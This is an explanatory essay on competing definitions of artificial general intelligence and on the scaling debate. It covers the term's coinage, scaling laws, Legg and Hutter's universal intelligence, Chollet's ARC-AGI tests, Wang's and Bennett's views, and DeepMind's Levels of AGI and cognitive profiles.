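# What counts as artificial general intelligence, and the aeroplane-and-bird analogy in the dispute over scaling

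## Where the term AGI came from, and what scaling means

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that could take on almost any kind of intellectual task, unlike a chess engine, which only plays chess. Researchers disagree about what else the term requires. Some require human-level skill, others require quick learning of unfamiliar tasks, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI by the paid work a system could do. A related dispute is whether developers can reach AGI just by making today's language models bigger. People on both sides often compare brains to birds and machines to aeroplanes.

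The definition of AGI became front-page news in September 2026. OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then announced that AGI had arrived. He offered no definition, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a declaration without one muddies the debate. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" only days before the launch. Those who declared AGI and those who objected had the same published test scores, and disagreed largely about what a score would have to show before the term applied.

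### A name coined twice

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could each set off an arms race too fast for anyone to stop. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise need a human mind. Such a system did not have to copy the brain or be conscious. He cared about whether software could take a person's place in work such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

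The phrase did not spread. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI and could not settle on a title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better. He heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

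The editors wanted to distinguish their aim from most AI research at the time, which went into programs for particular jobs. "People thought you were a nutcase" if you talked of building thinking machines in the 1990s, Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. The book's working title had been "Real AI", but Goertzel dropped it as too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, he said in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same goal, but its natural opposite is "weak AI", an odd label for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess extremely well. Philosophers also knew "strong AI" as John Searle's name for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one, which was not the editors' subject.

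Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI first meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that later writers weakened the term, in some cases by redefining it as the ability to do economically useful work. This is a fair account of what Goertzel's circle meant, but it does not fit Gubrud. Five years before Legg's email, Gubrud had defined the term by which human workers a machine could replace. Because the two coinages already differed in meaning, an appeal to the original meaning cannot settle much.

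### Generality, performance, superintelligence and consciousness

Goertzel had doubts about the word "general" from early on. No real system is totally general, since each has limits and handles some kinds of problem better than others. But some systems are more general than others, and he later gave a formal definition of generality that distinguished it from degree of intelligence.

Musser uses two machines to illustrate the separation between performance and generality. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any human being, but it can do only arithmetic. The first large language models (programs trained to predict text) were barely articulate, yet a user could ask them for nearly anything that can be put in words. The calculator scores very high on performance and very low on generality, while the early language models were the reverse. Progress on one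 dimension need not bring progress on the other.

The book that received the name AGI was about broad capabilities at the human level "and beyond", so the term involved both breadth and skill from the start. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language", and he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. Their claim is defensible if AGI requires only breadth, but someone who also requires the skill of a competent adult can accept the same facts and reject it. A definition based on breadth must also specify which tasks count, because a system that handles anything expressible in text covers a huge range of tasks but not physical ones such as cooking dinner.

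Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. A machine with the all-round ability of an ordinary office worker would count as AGI on many definitions but would not be superintelligent. Superintelligence might still follow AGI quickly. Gubrud thought that merely reproducing human intelligence in a computer would probably surpass human capability, because the machine would not tire and its owners could copy it without a twenty-year education. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point" and expects machines to pass it. These are predictions about what would follow AGI, and they give no reason to treat the two terms as synonyms.

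Consciousness, meaning whether a system has any inner experience, is also separate from AGI, which is defined by what a system can do. Gubrud made this distinction explicitly. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether the machine has a soul. Someone could believe that some abilities require experience, in which case evidence about one would bear on the other, but that claim needs its own argument.

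### How a language model works

The dispute centres on large language models, nearly all of which use the transformer, a neural-network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters.

To process text with a transformer, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. An operation called attention then compares each token's list with the lists for the tokens before it, gives each earlier token a weight, and blends in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. In "The nurse gave the boy a coat because he was shivering", attention can give "boy" a large weight when it updates the list for "he". A second operation then transforms each list separately. The transformer repeats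 both operations through many layers, then produces a probability for every token that could come next.

Training starts with next-word prediction. The network is given a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program compares these with the token that actually came next and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, Gwern stresses how little else went into GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and no training for specific tasks, yet it could do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and complete analogies when shown a few examples in its input.

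Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, offers a conjecture about why guessing words should produce that. In his account, a network can predict the answers to sums by memorising them, which is easier to learn at first. But a text collection the size of the Internet contains too many different sums to store. As examples accumulate, the memorised table keeps growing, while a general procedure for addition stays the same size and predicts every case. With a large enough network and enough data, training therefore eventually favours the procedure. Researchers still dispute how far this describes what happens inside these models.

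Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces complete answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For example, a human rater might choose the better of two replies, or software might check whether a piece of code passes its tests. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Brockman as saying that better initial training makes the later steps easier, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes while it tries out ideas.

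This second stage, reinforcement learning, matters when someone objects that language models "only predict the next word". Andreas Vlachos, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, made a careful version of the objection in 2025. Tangermann's *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious* reports his point that developers train models to predict the next word and then want them to reason. This accurately describes the first stage. The objection has less force against reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers directly, but only in fields where answers can be scored reliably.

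Developers can also improve a trained model's answers, without changing its parameters, by using more computation when it responds. The model may write out long intermediate working before replying, or produce several attempts from which it or another program selects one. Each additional token requires another pass through the network.

### What a scaling law measures

Scaling means increasing a model's size, training data and computation while keeping the basic method. Researchers track the effect on next-word training with a measure called loss. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. Lower loss is better. A probability of 1 for the correct token gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one quarter gives about 1.39.

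A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as models grow. A common form, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A and B are positive constants that set the size of the penalty for a finite model and for finite data.
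- a and b are positive exponents that set how quickly those two penalties shrink.

Researchers train a range of models, record the loss of each, and choose the values of E, A, B, a and b that fit best. If N grows while D stays fixed, A/N^a shrinks towards zero but B/D^b does not change, so enlarging the model without adding data soon does little to reduce the loss. Returns also diminish with each doubling of the parameters. If a is 0.3, for example, doubling them multiplies A/N^a by 2^−0.3, or about 0.81. Each doubling therefore removes about 19% of what remains of that term, which is a smaller amount every time, and requires adding twice as many parameters as the previous doubling.

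Computation ties the two together, since the arithmetic needed for training grows roughly in proportion to N times D. A simpler kind of law therefore relates loss to computation alone. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, which is about 0.89, a fall of about 11%. Halving the loss at that rate would take 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times. (This version has no floor. Once E enters the formula, only the part of the loss above E can shrink.)

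When a model's loss falls by 11%, from 2.00 to 1.78, the typical probability it gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 17%. Nobody can tell from that how much more intelligent the model is, or whether it can now debug a program or check a proof. Gwern, who was as enthusiastic about scaling as anyone in 2020, left open what real-world capabilities each further drop in loss would bring. He also found it odd that the standard language benchmarks had largely missed GPT-3's most striking improvements.

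It was impressive that GPT-3 continued a curve that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had drawn from smaller models, but Marcus is right that scaling laws are "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", as R&D World quotes him. They summarise past training runs and could stop holding. They also describe only next-word training, and L(N, D) has no term for reinforcement learning or for computation used while answering.

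### Three claims about scaling

People who argue over whether "scaling works" are often defending different propositions.

The weakest claim about scaling is that larger training runs keep producing more capable systems. Someone can believe this and still think scaling won't lead to AGI, because the gains might level off too low or become too expensive. Marcus rejects even this claim, at least as a reliable trend, and thinks it has already begun to fade.

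A much stronger claim is that scaling alone is enough for AGI, with no new kind of architecture or learning method. Gwern's essay is one of the best-known statements of this view. He wrote that, under the scaling hypothesis, intelligence is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at a scale nobody could then reach. But he also described GPT-3's design as obsolete and expected large text-trained models to become components of bigger systems. When asked whether GPT was part of AGI, he answered, "Not the whole picture, but a big part". Critics who reject the idea that a large enough GPT-3 would be an AGI are therefore arguing against a cruder claim than his.

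A middle view is that scaling plus new methods is enough to reach AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took roughly this position in September 2025, when he said AGI was five to ten years away and would probably need "one or two missing breakthroughs", according to Tangermann.

The line between scaling alone and scaling plus new methods depends on which methods count as new, so people can argue about it indefinitely unless they agree on a starting point. Reinforcement learning is decades old, but GPT-3 was trained without it. If GPT-3 is the starting point, developers stopped relying on scaling alone when they added reinforcement learning. But for someone starting from the systems of 2026, the claim that scaling is enough means that existing methods, including reinforcement learning and computation at answer time, only need to be scaled up.

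Whether scaling is "enough for AGI" also depends on the speaker's definition of AGI. If AGI requires only breadth, as Agüera y Arcas holds, scaling alone achieved it years ago. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire Internet, and should learn much better than people do from far less reading. By that standard, a model that improves only because its developers trained it on more text is no closer to AGI.

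## Definitions based on achieving goals and learning new skills

Bach's standard concerns how a system learns, whereas the best-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence concerns how well a system achieves goals. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, developed this definition with Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). They condensed informal definitions by psychologists and other experts into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part mathematically.

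### Universal intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. The environment sends the agent an observation and a number called the reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. Guessing one head every time is the best policy if the coins are fair, but another guess may be better if they are biased, and a capable agent learns this after some rounds and switches.

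The reward stands in for the goal. Legg and Hutter could not assume that every machine understands instructions, so they borrowed the method of animal trainers, who reward the behaviour they want. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
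- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print it with a loop. A long random string almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. In the formula, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

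The weights must be unequal, because infinitely many environments with the same positive weight would give an infinite total. (Relatedly, the No Free Lunch theorems show that no learner beats another when every possible problem counts equally.) Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Shown 2, 4, 6, 8, most people predict 10. A longer formula that fits the same four numbers predicts 58, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

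The choice of weights strongly affects which agent scores highest. If there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32.

| Agent | V where K = 2 | V where K = 3 | V where K = 5 | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the simplest environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.20 |
| Specialist in the most complex environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | about 0.03 |

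On Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent that masters the simplest of three environments and fails in the other two can score higher than one that does fairly well in all three. Their own example of a specialist, the chess computer Deep Blue, scores very badly. The rules of chess take many bits to describe, so even perfect play adds little to its score, and other environments add almost nothing. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which action has led to reward after which observation.

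The weights also depend on the programming language. The shortest program for a given environment may be longer in one language than in another, so Legg and Hutter fix a "reference machine", an idealised computer on which all the programs run. Switching machines lengthens the shortest program by at most a constant number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines, and they expect this constant to be small for any reasonable machine. Even a small constant can reverse the ranking in the three-environment case. If the shortest programs on a second machine were 5 bits long for the first environment and 2 bits for the third, the first specialist would fall from 0.25 to 0.03 while the generalist stayed at 0.20. Legg and Hutter think such changes would matter little for highly capable agents, but they concede that the order can change and that nobody has found an elegant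 solution. Bennett (2025) is harsher in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, citing a result that the right choice of machine can make any software agent optimal.

### Why nobody can compute it

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly for a real system because no program can work out K in every case. Proving that a program is the shortest for its task means ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run for ever, and no general method can tell which will stop. A search can keep finding shorter programs, but it cannot in general establish that it has found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable".

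Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a defect in the definition. Mathematicians can define a random sequence exactly, even though no finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence is random. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. A practical test of universal intelligence could estimate Υ, subject to sampling error, by generating programs at random, using each as an environment, and weighting the agent's results by program length.

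Under this definition, a system scores lower if it fails to exploit simple regularities outside its speciality. For example, one environment rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate, but an agent that cannot relate one action to the last will miss it. The definition sets no score at which a system becomes AGI. Legg and Hutter do not know how a person would score, since the human brain is rather specialised for human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might do about as well.

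Critics have also attacked the use of Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the razor as the reason for the weights. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives an example of how simplicity can mislead. A program learns that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero", which fails if −0.1 is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one would label −0.1 correctly. But if −0.1 were false, the shorter rule would be right and the longer program wrong. Bennett reports experiments on binary arithmetic in which picking the least restrictive hypothesis that met the requirements generalised 110–500% better than picking the simplest.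 These experiments are better evidence than Chollet's example, but they cover a very narrow domain, and Legg and Hutter only need simplicity to be a good guide on average.

### Chollet's definition: efficiency in acquiring skill

Υ doesn't depend on how an agent acquired its abilities. An agent can collect more reward by learning fast, or because its programmers wrote the right answers into it beforehand. François Chollet, then at Google, argued in a 2019 paper that most measures of machine intelligence share this flaw. With unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge, he says, developers can "buy" any level of skill at a task. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can infer that a person who plays it well is good at learning. We can't infer the same about a program that engineers built to play chess, because the program is a product of the engineers' intelligence.

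Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking account of what it knew already, how much experience it needed and how much the task required it to generalise. Each task contributes roughly

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the full formula averages this over the tasks and over the courses of training that lead the system to the required skill. The terms again use shortest programs.

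- Value is the importance that the evaluator attaches to the task.
- Skill is how well the system performs after training.
- Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is the fraction of a good solution that someone would still have to write, given the system as it was before training and the shortest program that handles all the training examples perfectly.
- Priors are the fraction of the solution that the system contained at the start.
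- Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives at each step of training, added up and expressed relative to the length of the solution.

If two learners reach the same score on a task, one after ten examples and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent on this definition, provided they started with similar knowledge, though not necessarily a million times more. Experience is a quantity of information, so examples add nothing if they are irrelevant or arrive after a system has stopped learning from them. Repeated examples still count, however, if the learner has not yet absorbed the information in them. With invented figures of 1 each for value and skill, 0.6 for difficulty and 0.2 for priors, a quick learner whose experience comes to 0.8 has a result of 0.6/1.0, or 0.6, while a slow learner whose experience comes to 7.8 has a result of 0.6/8.0,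 or 0.075. In practice the gap would probably be wider, because ten million examples are likely to include cases very like those in the final test, which would also lower the slow learner's difficulty term.

The comparison changes if the quick learner began with most of the answer. If its priors were 0.9, only about a tenth of the solution was missing, so neither the generalisation difficulty nor the result could be much above 0.1. This matters for a language model that picks up a task from ten examples in its input. Its earlier training on an enormous body of text may have contained much of the solution, and anyone applying Chollet's formula would have to count that as prior knowledge. Under this formula, a system scores lower if it needs huge amounts of relevant data, if its developer supplied the solution, or if its final skill is poor.

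Chollet defines intelligence relative to a chosen range of tasks and a chosen set of values, and he does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. He picks tasks that matter to people because he wants to measure human-like intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. An experienced doctor who now learns slowly may diagnose difficult cases far better than a quick student. Chollet's definition can rank the student as more intelligent, which many people would hesitate to do.

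### How the ARC-AGI tests apply the definition

Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, cannot be computed, so he designed a test that tries to control for priors and experience instead. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles contain no words or cultural symbols and rely only on core knowledge, psychologists' term for basic assumptions about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and geometry that people may have from birth. Each puzzle has its own rule, which should make memorising old puzzles useless, and the few examples give methods that need a lot of data little to learn from.

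The test remained difficult for AI systems for several years. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models that answer without extended reasoning still did poorly in March 2026, and substantial progress came only with models that reason at length before answering. The foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People need about 300 seconds for a typical ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for one from the first version.

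The foundation now believes that developers' training has undermined both versions, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The hidden puzzles then resemble ones the model has practised, so it is no longer learning from three or four examples. As evidence, the foundation cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to integers by the colours that ARC assigns to them, although the input gave only the integers and did not mention ARC. This strongly suggests that the model's training data included ARC material, but does not show how much that material contributed to its score. *PotARCin* (2026) addresses the related question of whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related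 tasks.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. Each turn shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the aim. To do well, a system needs four abilities:

- exploration, because it learns what the controls do only by trying them;
- modelling, which means turning what it has seen into predictions about what will happen next;
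- goal-setting, because it has to work out what counts as winning;
- planning and execution, including changing course when a plan fails.

The games have several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers excluded letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also made most of the hidden games harder than the public ones and different in kind, so that practising on the public set would help less.

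Scoring follows Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. If a reference human player needed h actions to finish a level and the system needed a actions, the level score is (h/a)², with a ceiling on the credit for beating the human. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the score measures how much experience of the game a system needed, which is close to Chollet's idea, but not how much computation it did between moves.

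To set the human standard, the foundation had ten members of the public attempt each game and kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

The best AI model scored 0.5% at release. The foundation initially refused to give models a harness (software around a model that supplies tools, memory and instructions) for official scores, because a harness can contain its designers' solutions. A harness developed at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Scores rose sharply within six months. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists a later model, GPT-6.2, at 100%.

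The makers still deny that a top score proves AGI. They define AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and success at a set of small games covers very little of that. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* points out that the games are deterministic, with closed-ended rules and goals, unlike most of the real world. Knoop said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. By the makers' definition, a system that learns the games far less efficiently than people do is not AGI, but one that learns them just as well might not be either.

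This position is consistent, and ARC Prize says it warned at launch that a perfect score would not be proof. But the makers had also expected the number of actions to keep separating people from machines, and within months it no longer did. They have not yet specified a result that would be sufficient proof. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the whole series, by tying general intelligence to one class of abstract puzzle, may end up measuring aptitude for that class. The objection applies to low scores as much as to high ones, since a system could be bad at unfamiliar coloured grids and still learn many other things quickly.

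### Wang: adaptation under limited resources

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that a system adapting under these conditions has finite memory and processing time, works in real time, and is open, meaning that its designers did not fix the content of its tasks in advance. It adapts by using past experience to predict what is coming and by dividing its limited resources among unlimited demands.

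*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that Wang's standard is also about effort more than outcome. A system that makes the best use of its knowledge and resources can fail at a task and still be intelligent. Following a fixed procedure for a task that its designers fully specified counts against a system, however well it performs. A calculator clearly fails this test. A language model is harder to judge because its parameters normally stay fixed after release, but it can still adjust its answers to new information in a conversation.

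Legg and Hutter had already considered an earlier version of Wang's definition and judged resource limits to be "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that limits need no mention if every real system has them, and that if someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had resources to spare. The two definitions give different results for AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that has the highest possible Υ and weighs every computable environment before each action. No physical machine could run it. AIXI is perfectly intelligent by Legg and Hutter's measure, but it does not face the shortage of resources that Wang requires. The argument that limits are superfluous is weak, because a limit that every real system shares can still determine what kind of design works. A system that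 cannot consider everything needs some way of choosing what to ignore.

Other critics think Wang gives too little credit for results. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about clever animals and human experts. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) offers such a definition, which keeps Wang's insistence on finite energy, time and memory but also requires that what a system learns improve its prediction, control and robustness. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang has defined intelligence and not artificial intelligence. Wang's definition also does not specify how much adaptation a system needs to qualify as AGI.

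### Bennett's artificial scientist

Michael Timothy Bennett, of the Australian National University, builds on Wang but does set a level, defining an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It has to choose which questions to pursue, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. A system that answers questions very well but depends on people to decide what to investigate would not qualify. Neither would one that needs far more data or energy than a scientist to adapt to something new, since Bennett counts both kinds of efficiency.

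Bennett rejects the definitions of Legg and Hutter and of Chollet because they treat intelligence as a property of software. A system's success depends on its program, the hardware that turns the program into behaviour, and the environment, including the people who judge the result. The same control program may succeed in one robot and fail in another with a jammed arm. Bennett calls the idea of a purely software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought the mind acted on the body through the pineal gland. He proposes assessing the program, body and environment together.

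This criticism applies more strongly to Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on a choice of machine, than to the rest of Legg and Hutter's framework. They define an agent as any rule for turning a history into actions, and they allow it to be a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. An evaluator could therefore treat a whole robot, including its jammed arm, as the agent.

Bennett's own way of comparing systems also has a problem. He counts A as more adaptable than B if A can complete every task that B can, and more. This rule cannot rank most interesting pairs. For example, a language model can translate between dozens of languages and a chemist can repair a leaking pump, but neither can do everything the other can. Read strictly, the rule would also mean that a machine that surpassed scientists in every field would not count as AGI if it failed at one task they find easy.

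Legg and Hutter's case against resource limits also applies to Bennett. They imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person, and observe that nobody would call it more intelligent than a person for having a smaller brain. By the same reasoning, a machine that used a power station's worth of electricity to make a scientist's discoveries would be expensive but no less intelligent, whereas Bennett would rate it lower for using so much electricity.

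## Definitions based on comparison with human abilities

Many definitions, including Bennett's artificial scientist, define AGI by comparing machines with people. Because people's abilities vary widely, any definition that requires "human-level" ability has to specify which people the machine must match.

### Which human?

The least demanding common standard is a typical adult. Shane Legg, according to The Decoder, uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. A well-educated adult is a higher standard, and the best specialist in each field is higher still, since the machine would have to match a top radiologist at reading X-rays and a top translator at translating. The most demanding standard is everything that any human has ever done.

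Demis Hassabis comes closest to using that last standard. CMSWire quotes him as defining AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he does not think solving an equation or proving someone else's conjecture is enough. He looks for the ground-breaking ideas of a new Einstein, or in the arts a new Picasso or Mozart. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he proposed an "Einstein test" at a summit in New Delhi that February. Legg calls roughly the same standard "full AGI", which covers new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg could therefore call a system a kind of AGI when Hassabis, his DeepMind co-founder, would not, even if they agreed on everything it does.

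A hypothetical system can plan a holiday, explain a tenancy agreement and learn a board game from its rules, all a little better than most adults. It reads X-rays better than 95% of the population but worse than most radiologists, and it has never had an important new scientific idea. If it has no serious gaps elsewhere, it meets a standard set by the median adult. Its X-ray reading alone is enough to fail a standard set by the best specialists, and it falls far short of Hassabis's standard.

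No human could meet Hassabis's standard either. A machine that had to match both Einstein and Mozart would need more breadth than any person has ever had. This standard is still short of superintelligence, but it is much closer to that than to the abilities of a typical adult.

### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) propose "Levels of AGI", a grid with performance on one axis and generality on the other, rather than choosing a single point of comparison.

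| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
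| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

A system in the bottom right-hand cell would be a superintelligence. (Level 4 was "Virtuoso" at first. Morris and colleagues now use "Exceptional", as DeepMind's 2025 safety plan does.)

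The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so the median is a much higher bar than the median of all adults. For example, hardly anyone knows both Finnish and Japanese, so a program that translates Finnish into Japanese as well as the median translator of that pair does better than nearly everyone on Earth, but it is rated only Competent at the task.

A system must reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks to earn a general rating. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, and so rated them "Emerging AGI". They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at the same level, because it requires breadth and little else. They consider "Competent AGI" the best match for many other definitions, including Legg's. The tasks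 need not be physical, and a system can qualify by demonstrating that it can do them, without being deployed. But a general system must be able to learn new skills and to recognise when it should ask a person for help.

The percentile thresholds are exact, but Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks "most" refers to or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people with uneven abilities are also generally intelligent. The scheme therefore doesn't determine whether a system that reached the 50th percentile on 85% of a reasonable list would be Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark, but suggest that one should keep growing as testers add tasks. In Legg's version of this idea, once a system has passed all the typical tasks, teams with full access to it search for weak points. If they find none after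 months, he would accept that it is AGI. This gives sceptics a fair chance to find a failure, though it doesn't produce a definite list of tasks.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection to the other axis, which is that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has levels of generality based on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered. The objection has merit, because Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower, but give it only two columns. A program that handled all office work but no scientific research would fit neither column well.

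Autonomy has a separate scale with six levels: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert that leads the work, and agent that acts alone. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people still choose which level to use. For example, a hospital could use an Expert AGI only as a consultant that answers when a doctor asks. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so the hospital's system might not qualify if that phrase refers to what the hospital lets it do rather than what it can do.

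### Cognitive profiles

A single level does not show where a system is weak. DeepMind's later work replaces it with a profile of separate abilities. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties that research on human cognition suggests are important. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

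In the evaluation, testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions it has not seen before, and an independent party checks the results. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

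Levels of AGI uses a different comparison group. A system with the legal knowledge of a good first-year law student would do very well against adults with a school education but badly against lawyers, the relevant group under that older scheme. "50th percentile" therefore describes a different achievement in each paper.

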